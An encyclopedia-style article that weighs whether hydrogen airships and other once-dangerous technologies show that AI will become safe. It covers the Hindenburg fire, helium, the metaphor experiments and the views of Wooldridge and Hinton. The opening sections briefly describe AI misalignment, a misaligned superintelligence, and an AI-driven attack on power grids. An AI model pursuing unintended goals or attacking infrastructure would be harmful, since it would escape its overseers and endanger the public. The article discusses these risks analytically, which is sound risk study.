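# Historical analogies for AI risk: hydrogen airships and other dangerous technologies that were made safer

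## The argument from technologies that became safer

Historical analogies for AI risk are comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and older technologies that killed people when they were new, among them hydrogen airships, steam boilers, aircraft, mains electricity, cars and nuclear reactors. People draw these comparisons for different ends. Some want to show that AI will become safe in its turn, much as flying did. Others expect a public disaster like the fire that destroyed the German airship *Hindenburg* in 1937, and others again are looking for an inspection regime or an accident-investigation board that governments could copy. The hopeful version makes the largest claim, and it is easiest to examine as a numbered argument:

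1. Many technologies were dangerous when they were new.
2. Their accident rates, meaning harm divided by use (deaths per passenger carried, for instance, or per mile travelled), fell greatly.
3. Identifiable causes brought the fall: safer materials; safety codes, which are written technical rules for design, materials and testing that a builder must meet; learning from accidents; and liability or other law.
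4. The same causes can work on AI.

The conclusion is that AI's danger will fall too, without intolerable harm on the way.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about history, and a historian can check them one technology at a time, provided that nobody picked the technologies because they turned out well. Premise 4 contains the analogy with AI. Someone can grant all four premises and still resist the conclusion. Premise 4 is only that the old causes can work on AI, whereas the conclusion is that the danger will fall, which requires somebody to write the codes and pay the inspectors. The premises also put no limit on the harm along the way. A society can bear to learn from accidents when each one is small, but the method is useless against a failure that leaves nobody able to try again, which is the worry behind the phrase "first critical try".

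The kind of AI also matters. Premise 4 is easy to accept for a spam filter, but most of the dispute concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and, increasingly, AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps with limited human direction. Unlike a boiler, an AI system might pursue goals that its developers did not intend, a fault that researchers call misalignment. Those who fear the worst usually have in mind a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

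### Accident rate, total harm and worst case

Premise 2 is about accident rates, but "intolerable harm" in the conclusion is a different measure. A hypothetical passenger vehicle shows how much the two can diverge.

| | First decade | Fifth decade |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1 million | 50 million |
| Deaths per million trips | 100 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 500 |
| People aboard the largest vehicle | 20 | 400 |

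The accident rate has fallen by 90 percent, but people make fifty times as many trips, so total deaths have risen fivefold. The worst possible crash, counting only the people aboard, would now kill 400 people instead of 20. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise a tenfold improvement in safety by citing the accident rate.

Whether a falling accident rate makes total harm tolerable depends on how fast use grows and how large a single accident can become. For a vehicle, the number of seats gives a rough idea of how large an accident can be. For AI there is no agreed estimate, nor is there an obvious unit of use for calculating an accident rate. Harm could be measured per conversation, per hour of an agent's work or per model released, and each would give a different rate. Even if harm per conversation fell steeply, total harm could still rise if the number of conversations grew faster.

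### Reassurance, warning and advice

Reassurance is the hardest conclusion to support with a historical case. The argument that engineers will make AI safe because they made boilers safe depends on all four premises and on some limit to the harm in the meantime. To support a warning, it is enough to show that something that caused harm in the past, such as competition to launch before testing is complete, is also at work in AI, even if the older technology later became safe. Someone who uses a historical case to recommend an institution has to show that the institution reduced the harm, rather than arriving while the harm was falling for other reasons, and that the conditions it depended on also hold for AI. The two technologies can differ in every other respect.

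A case can fail for one of these uses and still serve another. Boiler explosions killed people for much of the nineteenth century before design codes and inspection became widespread, so this history offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks AI's worst accident would be far larger than a burst boiler. It may still be good evidence that an inspector whom the manufacturer cannot dismiss will find faults that the manufacturer overlooks, because that doesn't depend on the size of the explosion. If deaths on hydrogen airships ended because people stopped flying in them, the *Hindenburg* case offers no reassurance and doesn't support premise 2, but it is still a reasonable warning about what a filmed disaster can do to an industry.

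The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes between using an analogy heuristically, to suggest lines of inquiry and possible solutions, and using it to justify a conclusion. An official who reads about boiler inspection to get ideas for AI inspection is using the analogy heuristically and risks little beyond wasted time. The hopeful argument has to meet a higher standard because it uses the analogy as justification.

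### How much comparisons sway people

Past technologies make up a small part of the analogies people use for AI. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, collected 55 analogies in *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI that he does not claim is exhaustive. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is (a black box, a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, a judge) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of existential risk). The list does not include airships or boilers. It does include electricity and the internal combustion engine, as examples of technologies that enable many others, but the policy questions Maas attaches to them concern economic growth and inequality, not electrocution or road deaths. The list also includes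 "frontier" and "agent", which sound like plain descriptions. Maas notes that "frontier" suggests both danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild space with little oversight.

Maas thinks that such choices have consequences. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, used as warnings, influenced the early public debate on nanotechnology. Proposals to model an international AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, imply that AI resembles what those bodies deal with. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas also fears that lawmakers who think of AI as a product will turn to consumer-safety law and overlook risks that arise during development. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that researchers in this field tend to invent a new classification for each study.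 He proposes a common set of 49 frames, derived from a database of 685 metaphors and checked against 82 earlier studies.

Maas cites an experiment on crime as a reason not to exaggerate how strongly metaphors move opinion. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of those who had read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who had read about a virus. Most of the others proposed social reform. As Maas points out, a majority favored enforcement under both metaphors. In a second experiment, a majority favored enforcement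 only under the beast metaphor (59 percent, against 37 percent under the virus), but only after the researchers had reclassified the people who simply wanted more police according to what they thought police officers were for. Hardly any students noticed the metaphor's influence, and only 3 percent in the first experiment named it as the part of the report that had moved them.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky called the effect strong because it was larger than the gap of 8 or 9 percentage points they found between Republicans and other Americans. Later work has not supported that judgement. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the test in Dutch and English and added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 participants, the average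 preference on a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement) was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version. In the two experiments that measured people's views before and after reading about crime, the reading pushed them towards enforcement whatever the wording.

The original researchers replied in Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They argued that Americans had come to see one of the possible answers, neighbourhood watch schemes, as reform instead of enforcement. With that answer reclassified, 34.0 percent of the beast readers and 29.6 percent of the virus readers chose enforcement, in data pooled from both laboratories. The reclassification invites suspicion because it rescued the result after the fact, and under the old classification the difference ran in the opposite direction. But the researchers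 had survey evidence for the change, and they also ran a new experiment without the disputed answer. In that experiment, 61.0 percent of the beast readers and 53.4 percent of the virus readers chose enforcement, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Enforcement was chosen by 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats, so party now mattered about three times as much as metaphor.

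A smaller study, Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), did little to settle the question. Among its 115 participants, the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis excluded the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally.

Together, the later experiments suggest an effect of perhaps four to eight percentage points, if there is one. All of them were about crime, on which most people already have opinions. Stone argues that metaphors have more influence when the audience is unfamiliar with the subject and anxious about it, as with AI. That is plausible, but the crime experiments cannot settle it. For the historical cases, the larger danger is probably that legislators and engineers who reason from a comparison deliberately and at length may do so badly.

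### Testing an analogy

In an analogy, the source is the familiar case we reason from, and the target is the new case we reason about. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The airship comparison therefore depends on whether relations carry over from airships to AI, such as the relation between a builder's incentives and the risks the builder takes. The physical difference between a gas-filled aircraft and a file of numbers is no objection to it.

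The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a practical way to check this in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She divided the features of a source into those the target is known to share, those it is known to lack, and those it may or may not share. In her example, which compares gas molecules to billiard balls, the molecules share the balls' motion and impact but not their colour. An analogy is informative only if it supports a guess about the features in the third group. For such a guess to be good, Hesse required the unknown feature to be causally connected, in the source, to the known similarities. Even a long list of similarities does not support the guess if none of them is connected to that feature.

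Known differences deserve as much attention as known similarities. Morgan (1997) makes this point in *The Technology of Analogical Models*, a paper on the economist Irving Fisher's models of money. Morgan is disagreeing with Hesse, who attributes an analogy's creative value to its unknown features. Maas similarly recommends asking which features of AI a metaphor hides, what follows from hiding them, and which other metaphor one could have chosen. He thinks metaphors are never simply wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose.

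An analogy between hydrogen airships and frontier AI models might claim that developers will be able to remove the danger from AI, just as airship builders could remove the danger of fire by replacing hydrogen, the flammable gas that kept airships up, with helium, which does not burn. The two technologies have some real similarities. Members of the public rely on both without being able to judge the danger for themselves. Both attracted rival builders and governments seeking national prestige, and in both cases the builders knew of a serious hazard and went ahead.

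The differences between airships and AI are at least as clear as the similarities. An airship burns in one place, but a developer can run copies of a model in thousands of places at once, all with the same fault. An AI agent, unlike hydrogen, chooses its next step. Airship builders also knew that the fire danger came from a single ingredient, hydrogen, whose chemistry was familiar, and they knew of a substitute.

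The claim depends on one of the unknown features, which is whether the danger of a frontier model can be separated from its usefulness. A model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can also find the flaw for an attacker, which suggests that separation will be harder than replacing hydrogen with helium. The known similarities (prestige, rivalry and an uninformed public) may explain why builders accepted a risk, but they have no causal connection with whether a harmless substitute exists. On Hesse's test, then, the airship gives fair support to a warning about builders' motives but very little to the hope of a simple replacement. That hope also assumes that helium ended the danger of airship travel.

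## Hydrogen airships: what made them dangerous and what ended the danger

An airship floats because it weighs less than the air it displaces. A rigid airship, the type Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin first flew over Lake Constance in 1900, has a metal frame that keeps the hull in shape and separate bags inside, called gas cells, that hold the lifting gas. The *Hindenburg*, which entered service in 1936, was about 804 feet long. It had sixteen gas cells between the rings of an aluminium-alloy frame, a painted fabric cover, and four diesel engines hung from the hull. The passengers lived inside the hull, beneath the gas. These details come from the American accident board's report, which appears alongside the German one in Knight's *A Comparative Digest of the Investigations and Findings* (1938).

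The crew controlled the ship's height mainly by dropping water ballast to rise and releasing gas through valves at the top of the hull to sink. Gas expands as a ship climbs, so the gas cells also had valves that opened automatically when the cells were full. A ship crossing an ocean grew lighter as it burned tons of fuel, so the captain often had to release gas before landing. On a hydrogen ship, this put flammable gas into the air minutes before the ground crew took hold of the ropes.

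### Why the builders used hydrogen

Hydrogen gave the most lift. By the American board's figures, 1,000 cubic feet of air weighed about 75 pounds and the same volume of hydrogen about 5, so that much hydrogen could lift about 70 pounds. Helium is about twice as heavy as hydrogen and would have lifted about 65 pounds, or 7 percent less. The frame, engines and fuel weigh the same with either gas, so nearly all of the lost lift comes out of the payload. The *Hindenburg* normally held 6.71 million cubic feet of gas, so switching to helium would have reduced its lift by about 33,500 pounds. Its payload of passengers, mail and freight was about 42,000 pounds. The Zeppelin company had designed the ship with helium in mind, and when it settled for hydrogen it used some of the extra lift to add passenger cabins.

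Hydrogen was also cheap, and any industrial country could make it. Helium came from natural gas fields in the United States.

Pure hydrogen does not burn, because fire needs oxygen. It becomes dangerous when it mixes with air, and the range of dangerous mixtures is very wide. The American board put it at roughly 4.5 to 62 percent hydrogen, with explosive burning between 15 and 45 percent, and modern handbooks give about 4 to 75 percent by volume. The German Investigation Commission's *Hindenburg Accident Report* gives a lower limit of 15 percent "in weight", which must be a slip, since such a mixture would be about 72 percent hydrogen by volume. Because the range is so wide, gas from almost any leak passes through it while escaping, and a very weak spark is then enough to ignite it.

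The Zeppelin company tried to keep hydrogen away from air, and sparks away from both. The wall of each gas cell had a gas-tight film between two layers of cotton and let through only about a litre of gas per square metre a day. Shafts between the cells carried stray gas up to hoods on the roof. Electricians wired the ship to the German code for mines where flammable gas collects, and ran no cables through the upper half of the hull except in the nose. They also connected the metal parts electrically so that no spark could jump between them. Engineers checked by experiment that sparks from the diesel exhausts did not light a mixture of hydrogen and air. Stewards collected passengers' matches and lighters, and smoking was allowed only in a single room behind an airlock, kept at a higher pressure than the air outside.

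Crews also had a rule against releasing gas in a thunderstorm. The space physicist A. J. Dessler (2004), in *The Hindenburg Hydrogen Fire*, traces it to two airships that lightning set on fire while they were venting hydrogen. Lightning struck the *Hindenburg* several times and burned holes up to 5 centimetres wide in the cover, but nothing else happened as long as no free hydrogen was present.

### The record before 1937

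These precautions seemed to work on German passenger ships. DELAG, the Zeppelin company's airline, carried more than 10,000 paying passengers on over 1,500 flights between 1910 and 1914, most of them sightseeing trips, and none of the passengers died. The *Graf Zeppelin* began flying in 1928, went round the world in 1929 and later ran a regular service to Brazil. By the usual count it carried 13,110 passengers on 590 flights, over more than a million miles, again without a death. The *Hindenburg* carried 2,798 passengers and made 34 ocean crossings in 1936.

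The airline did lose ships. Bad weather and a failing engine brought the first *Deutschland* down in a forest in 1910, and the *Schwaben* burned on the ground at Düsseldorf in 1912, probably because its rubberised gas cells rubbed together and sparked. Later builders changed the cell fabric. The German Investigation Commission wrote in its report on the *Hindenburg* that German Zeppelin traffic had gone decades without an accident while using hydrogen, which is true only if an accident means the death of a passenger on a commercial flight. A German navy airship, the L 2, had burned in the air in 1913, killing all 28 people aboard.

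Outside Germany the record was much worse. The British R38 broke in two during a turning test over Hull in 1921 and caught fire, and 44 of the 49 people aboard died. In February 1922 the *Roma*, a US Army airship built in Italy, went out of control at Norfolk, Virginia, hit high-voltage power lines and burned, killing 34 of the 45 people aboard. American military airships used helium from then on.

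The British government built the R101 to show that airships could link the empire. In October 1930 it left for India in bad weather with the air minister aboard, after hurried alterations and too few trials. It lost height over northern France, struck a hillside near Beauvais at low speed and caught fire. Of the 54 people aboard, 48 died. The official inquiry thought that the forward gas cells had lost gas in the storm, and found that the ship would not have left that evening except for reasons of public policy. Britain gave up large airships and scrapped the R101's sister project, the R100, which had flown to Canada and back.

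### The fire at Lakehurst

The *Hindenburg* left Frankfurt on the evening of 3 May 1937 with 36 passengers and 61 crew, on its first North Atlantic crossing of the season. Headwinds made it about half a day late. When it reached the naval air station at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on the afternoon of 6 May, a thunderstorm was approaching, and the captain, Max Pruss, waited along the coast for the weather to clear. At 7:08 p.m. local daylight time, the station radioed that he should land as soon as possible. The storm front had passed, but light rain was still falling and the relative humidity was 98 percent.

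The stern hung low on the approach. The crew released gas from the forward cells three times, dropped 1,100 kilograms of water from the rear and sent six men to the bow to level the ship. Albert Sammt, the second in command, thought the stern was heavy because of the way the fuel had burned off, and he was not worried. Hugo Eckener, the head of the Zeppelin company, was not aboard, but he later calculated from the crew's testimony that the ship must have been badly out of balance. He suspected something unusual had happened in the stern before the landing began.

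At 6:21 the crew dropped two ropes from the bow. The ship was nearly still and about 200 feet up. The ground crew coupled the port rope to a winch line and pulled it tight as the ship drifted. About four minutes after the ropes fell, R. H. Ward, who led the men on the port rope, noticed the fabric fluttering high on the port side near the tail, over gas cell 5. It looked to him as though gas was pushing against it from inside. Helmut Lau, a crewman in the lower tail fin, heard a muffled bang like a kitchen gas ring lighting and saw a bright glow through the wall of cell 4.

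Flames then appeared on top of the ship, just ahead of the upper fin, and spread forward through the hull. As the rear gas cells burned, the stern lost lift and sank while the bow pointed upwards. The American board estimated that the main body of the ship hit the ground 32 seconds after the first flame appeared. No film shows the fire starting, because the cameramen were filming the landing ropes in the bow.

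The fire killed 13 passengers, 22 crew and one member of the ground crew. Smithsonian Magazine points out that 62 of the 97 people aboard survived, far more than the film of the fire suggests. The burning gas rose away from the passenger decks, and the ship came down gradually enough for people to jump.

### One accident in a small record

Before that evening, no passenger had died on a German commercial airship. DELAG, the *Graf Zeppelin* and the *Hindenburg* had together carried about 26,000 passengers, not counting a short-lived service in 1919 and a few flights early in 1937.

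| | Passengers carried | Passenger deaths | Deaths per 10,000 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 May 1937 | about 26,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 6 May 1937 | about 26,000 | 13 | 5 |

Within half a minute, the passenger death rate rose from zero to one in 2,000. As far as anyone can tell, the airships had been about this dangerous all along, but the earlier record was too short to show it.

The spotless record on 5 May was too short to rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a fatal accident every 750 flights. It covered about 2,240 flights, which are a better unit to count than passengers because passengers in a crash tend to die together. If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 2,240, that chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/2,240, or 1 in 750.

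With one fatal accident in the record, the best estimate becomes 1 in 2,240 flights, but the 95 percent range still runs from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 88,000. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation ignores the differences between a half-hour tour over Saxony and a three-day Atlantic crossing. It seems clear that the clean record was real but was very weak evidence that hydrogen was under control. Even the best estimate would be a poor safety record for a mass industry, since 100,000 flights a day at that rate would lead to about 45 fatal accidents daily.

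### What started the fire

Whether helium was the right remedy depends on what caused the disaster. If the hydrogen burned first and fastest, helium would have prevented it, but if the fabric cover was to blame, a helium ship with the same cover might have burned too.

The American and German investigators agreed on most of the explanation. Hydrogen leaked from cell 4 or 5, mixed with air under the cover at the top of the stern, and caught fire from an electrical discharge. They ruled out engine sparks, radio transmissions, a broken propeller and a short circuit, or thought them very unlikely. Neither group found evidence of sabotage, but the Germans and Charles Rosendahl, the Lakehurst commander, would not rule it out, according to Dominion's *Cause of Disaster* (1937).

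They disagreed about the discharge. The Americans favoured a brush discharge, or St Elmo's fire, which is a faint continuous flow of electricity from a pointed object into the air. On this account, the landing ropes connected the ship to the ground, the charged air above it drew electricity out of the high points near the tail, and the discharge lit the leaking gas. Nobody saw the discharge, but it would have been invisible in daylight. The National Bureau of Standards lit hydrogen with a brush discharge in the laboratory, but only after making the discharge stronger and the gas flow slower than in earlier attempts. Whitehead, an expert witness, objected that a dry rope could not have carried enough current and that the first glow appeared well away from the tip of the fin.

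The German Investigation Commission favored an ordinary spark inside the ship as the cause. The metal frame lost its charge to the ground through the ropes, but the rain-soaked patches on the cover lost theirs more slowly because the fabric conducted electricity poorly. When the voltage difference grew large enough, a spark jumped from a wet patch to the frame. In model experiments at Gräfelfing, near Munich, researchers recreated these conditions and often set the gas alight. The German explanation has better experimental support because the tests reproduced the whole arrangement and not just the last step, but they show only that the fire could have started that way.

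The Germans suggested that the leak began when a bracing wire snapped and cut a gas cell. Eckener thought the sharp turn before landing might have strained the tail enough to break a wire. The Americans offered no explanation for the leak, and the fire had destroyed nearly all the evidence. The German commission also had a conflict of interest, since its members included Eckener, who ran the Zeppelin company, and Ludwig Dürr, the company's chief designer. It concluded that everyone responsible had done everything possible to prevent an accident.

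In the 1990s Addison Bain, a retired NASA hydrogen specialist, proposed that the cover, not the hydrogen, had caused the fire. According to the American Physical Society, he obtained surviving pieces of fabric in 1994, had volunteers analyse them with an infrared spectrograph and an electron microscope, and concluded that an electrical discharge had lit the lacquers and metallic paints. He pointed out that hydrogen burns with an almost invisible flame, while witnesses saw a bright fire. The broadcaster WHAS11 reports that he also found a 1937 letter in which the Zeppelin company told its paint supplier that the cover caught fire readily in electrostatic tests.

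Dessler, Overs and Appleby (2005), in *The Hindenburg Fire*, tested the idea by making replica samples of the cover from the recipe Bain had published, laying them flat and measuring how fast they burned. They then calculated how long a flame moving at that speed would take to cover the 200 metres from the upper fin to the nose.

| Fabric | Time to burn 10 cm | Implied time for 200 m |
|---|---|---|
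| Plain cotton | 29 seconds | 16 hours |
| Copy of the upper *Hindenburg* cover | 68 seconds | 38 hours |
| Similar cover with a far more flammable paint, not used on the ship | 21 seconds | 12 hours |

The ship burned in 34 seconds. The 38 hours is not a prediction, because a large fire heats the fabric ahead of it and spreads much faster than a flame on a small strip. But supporters of the theory still have to explain a difference of a factor of about 4,000, and why the painted cloth burned more slowly than bare cotton. Dessler and colleagues add that the hydrogen airships shot down in the First World War burned just as brightly and in less than a minute, regardless of their paint. Burning hydrogen ignites fabric and makes everything around it glow, like the mantle of a gas lamp.

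The energy of the spark is a further problem for Bain's theory. Dessler calculated that lighting the damp paint would have taken about 23 joules, more than 2,000 times the 0.01 joule that a charged panel of the cover could have supplied at most. A mixture of hydrogen and air needs only about 0.00002 joule, so a 0.01-joule spark would have been about 500 times stronger than necessary to light it. Bain's letter is good evidence that the cover could burn and that the company worried about it, but not that the cover was the main fuel.

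Later experiments have supported the original inquiries. Aviation Safety Network summarises a study in which the British engineer Jem Stansfield and his colleagues concluded that the ship had picked up a charge from the thunderstorm, that hydrogen had leaked into the shafts and that the landing ropes had then connected the ship to the ground. In 2021 Konstantinos Giapis, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, ran tests for a television documentary. To explain the four-minute delay, he proposed that the ropes earthed the frame almost at once and that the cover then needed several minutes to gather enough charge for a spark. Nobody can now prove the exact sequence, but helium would almost certainly have prevented this fire.

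### The helium that Germany could not buy

Helium had once been a laboratory rarity. According to *The Zeppelin Reborn*, an article that seems to date from 1938, helium had cost about $2,000 a cubic foot forty years earlier. By the time the article appeared, American engineers were separating it from natural gas in the Southwest for perhaps a cent a cubic foot. At that price, filling a ship the size of the *Hindenburg* would have cost about $70,000.

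US law was the obstacle to using helium abroad. The United States was practically the only producer, and its military wanted the gas for its own airships. Congress put exports under government control in 1925, and Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025) dates the effective ban to the Helium Control Act of 1927. Both laws came years before the Nazis took power, so the ban did not begin as a measure against Hitler.

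The fire briefly changed American policy. Congress authorised helium sales to Germany later in 1937, and the Zeppelin company arranged to buy about 18 million cubic feet for a new sister ship of the *Hindenburg*, the second to be named *Graf Zeppelin*. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, then stopped the sale, arguing that helium had military value. Northern Advocate's *Germany Asks U.S. About Helium* (1938) reported this in April, a month after Germany annexed Austria. According to Press Association's *Helium Supplies*, the five other cabinet members on the National Munitions Control Board thought the quantity too small to matter militarily, but the law required a unanimous decision, and President Roosevelt felt he had no power to overrule Ickes. Eckener said he did not see how Zeppelin services could continue.

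The older *Graf Zeppelin* was on its way home from Brazil when the *Hindenburg* burned, and the company withdrew it from passenger service as soon as it landed. The new *Graf Zeppelin*, filled with hydrogen, first flew in September 1938. It made 30 flights but never carried a paying passenger, and the German government had it broken up in 1940.

A safer substitute therefore existed, engineers understood it, and it had become affordable, but the people who most needed it could not get it. Ickes had a defensible reason for withholding it. A government that holds the only supply of a safety measure may have aims besides the safety of foreign passengers.

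### What happened to the helium ships

The United States Navy had plenty of helium and operated four large rigid airships filled with it between 1923 and 1935, but three of them crashed.

The *Shenandoah*, a navy airship filled with helium, which is safer than hydrogen, flew into a violent squall over Ohio in September 1925. Rising air carried it up faster than the crew could control, and the hull broke apart. Fourteen of the 43 people aboard died. The navy had removed some of the automatic gas valves before the flight, partly to save expensive helium. Critics argued that the trapped gas had expanded and damaged the frame, which would mean that helium's scarcity contributed to the crash. The court of inquiry could not determine whether gas pressure had weakened the ship before the storm broke it.

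The *Akron* crashed off New Jersey in April 1933 after flying into a storm at night. Downdraughts forced it so low that its tail struck the sea. Of the 76 people aboard, 73 died, about twice the death toll of the *Hindenburg*. Most drowned or died of cold, because the ship carried almost no life-saving equipment.

In 1934, rough air over Texas damaged the structure around the tail of its sister ship, the *Macon*. The navy reinforced part of it but had not finished work on the upper fin when a gust tore that fin away off California in February 1935. The wreckage punctured the rear gas cells, and the ship settled into the Pacific. Dessler and colleagues note that the ship's flares ignited some petrol on the water, but only late in the ditching. The navy had learned from the *Akron* to carry life jackets and rafts, and only two people died.

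| Airship | Date | Gas | Aboard | Killed aboard | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R38 | August 1921 | hydrogen | 49 | 44 | hull broke, then fire |
| *Roma* | February 1922 | hydrogen | 45 | 34 | loss of control, power lines, then fire |
| *Shenandoah* | September 1925 | helium | 43 | 14 | hull broke in a squall |
| R101 | October 1930 | hydrogen | 54 | 48 | loss of height in bad weather, impact, then fire |
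| *Akron* | April 1933 | helium | 76 | 73 | storm, impact with the sea |
| *Macon* | February 1935 | helium | about 80 | 2 | fin torn off, slow descent into the sea |
| *Hindenburg* | May 1937 | hydrogen | 97 | 35 | fire |

The *Hindenburg* is the only ship in the table on which the fire came first. On the other hydrogen ships, the hull broke or the crew lost control, and the gas then made the accident much worse. Helium improved people's chances of surviving an accident, though it could not keep a light, 800-foot hull from breaking up in a storm. The R38, which used hydrogen, and the *Shenandoah*, which used helium, both broke up in the air. Ninety percent of those aboard the R38 died, while two-thirds of those aboard the *Shenandoah* survived, many of them by riding pieces of the hull to the ground like free balloons. Two accidents prove little, but the difference is probably due to the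 fact that helium does not burn.

### Why the large airships disappeared

The *Hindenburg* cruised at about 75 miles an hour. On its last voyage, it took three days to carry 36 passengers and 61 crew from Frankfurt to Lakehurst, where a ground party of 231 was waiting to help it land. Pan American's flying boats, which were roughly twice as fast, were already carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and began carrying them across the Atlantic in June 1939. Aeroplanes were still far from safe, but they needed much less labour and could fly many more trips. The Second World War ended any remaining chance for the German airships.

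It is therefore hard to say how much the fire mattered. The film of the burning ship made hydrogen passenger flights unsellable almost immediately, which is why the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge uses "Hindenburg moment" for a disaster that could destroy confidence in AI. But the American navy had stopped building large rigid airships after losing the *Macon*, two years before the fire, and Britain had stopped after losing the R101. With helium, Germany might have kept a luxury service going for a few more years, but the ships were slow, storms had repeatedly destroyed others of their type, and aeroplanes were getting better every year.

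The claim that airships "were made safe" is true of one hazard, since helium completely removed the danger of burning lifting gas. But almost nobody flew in a large passenger airship after May 1937, so nobody showed that these airships were safe overall. Deaths stopped because the flights stopped, so the case does not support premise 2 of the hopeful argument.

Smaller airships are a better example of success. The American navy flew helium blimps, which have no rigid frame, until 1962. The Zeppelin NT, a semi-rigid ship that carries about a dozen passengers, has taken tourists over southern Germany since 2001. By 2009 it had carried more than 55,000 people, over twice the total for all the German flights in the table of passenger deaths. It holds about one twenty-fourth as much gas as the *Hindenburg* did, steers with swivelling propellers and stays on the ground in bad weather. In California,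 LTA Research has been testing Pathfinder 1, a rigid helium airship about 124 metres long, but does not run a passenger service.

Airships filled with helium can still burn, even small ones. In 2011 a Goodyear blimp caught fire while landing at Reichelsheim in Germany, apparently because of its fuel. The pilot, Michael Nerandzic, brought it low enough for his three passengers to jump out, and died when it rose again without their weight.

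The US Federal Aviation Administration does not accept hydrogen as a lifting gas in its design criteria for airships, and passenger airships now use helium. European sports balloonists still fly with hydrogen, in small baskets with few people aboard. Some engineers would like to bring it back for uncrewed cargo airships because helium is expensive and sometimes in short supply.

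## Whether one disaster can end a technology

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in February 2026 that AI runs a real risk of a moment like the *Hindenburg* fire. In a Guardian interview quoted by Futurism, he said the fire had destroyed interest in airships around the world and that the airship was "a dead technology from that point on". He blamed the way companies bring AI to market. He said that the technology is very promising, but that companies have not tested it as rigorously as one would like, and that "the commercial pressure behind it is unbearable".

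Wooldridge said the disaster might be a software update for self-driving cars that kills people, or a decision by an AI system that ruins a large company, much as a single trader's hidden losses of £827 million ruined the British bank Barings in 1995. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), a summary of a radio interview he gave in New Zealand that March, adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems. By then he was predicting that such a disaster would happen.

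Wooldridge does not oppose AI. On 18 February he gave a prize lecture in London on the odd ways chatbots fail, and he insisted that the talk was not a critique of AI, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). Current systems cannot tell what is true or recognise the limits of their knowledge, according to the advance description in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026). He told The Guardian that he would prefer an AI that talked like the computer in an early *Star Trek* episode, which answers a question by saying it has "insufficient data".

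Airships only partly fit his account. The R101 is a better example of haste than the *Hindenburg*, though the pressure came from a government rather than customers. "Dead technology" is also too strong, since large airships were already in decline before the *Hindenburg* fire and small ones still fly.

### A risk to the technology and a risk to people

Wooldridge claims that a disaster could destroy confidence in AI. That is a risk to the technology, and it differs from the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence, which he has rejected. In *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about*, an interview from before his 2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, he called the existential threat overstated and the harms that AI can already cause, including deaths, understated.

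Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, takes nearly the opposite view. Kennedy (2026) asked him in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he said there was "a significant chance of that". The "Chernobyl" he expects is a much smaller event. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* that Hinton imagines an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that blacks out a large area or stops the financial system for a while. He expects it in late 2026 or in 2027, thinks the world could recover, and hopes it would make political leaders pay attention.

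Wooldridge and Hinton therefore have similar events in mind, but Wooldridge fears that such an event would end public interest in AI, while Hinton hopes it would lead to serious regulation. Company heads side with Wooldridge if UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* ("Our own Chernobyl awaits us") is right that they fear AI will lose trust as nuclear power did. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately rehearsing the political aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

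Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone might welcome a collapse of confidence in AI because it could reduce that risk, even though an investor would consider the collapse a catastrophe. Wooldridge's warning does not apply to the worst case, in which AI kills everyone and nobody is left to lose confidence in it.

### Five disasters and their sequels

| Disaster | Deaths | Legal change | What became of the technology |
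|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | about 1,500 | first international convention on ship safety, 1914 | liners carried most Atlantic travellers until the late 1950s |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | more than 100 | US law requiring evidence of safety before a new drug's sale, 1938 | doctors went on prescribing sulfanilamide in other forms |
| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | 36 | US law permitting helium exports, 1937, though Germany never got the gas | hydrogen passenger service ended almost at once |
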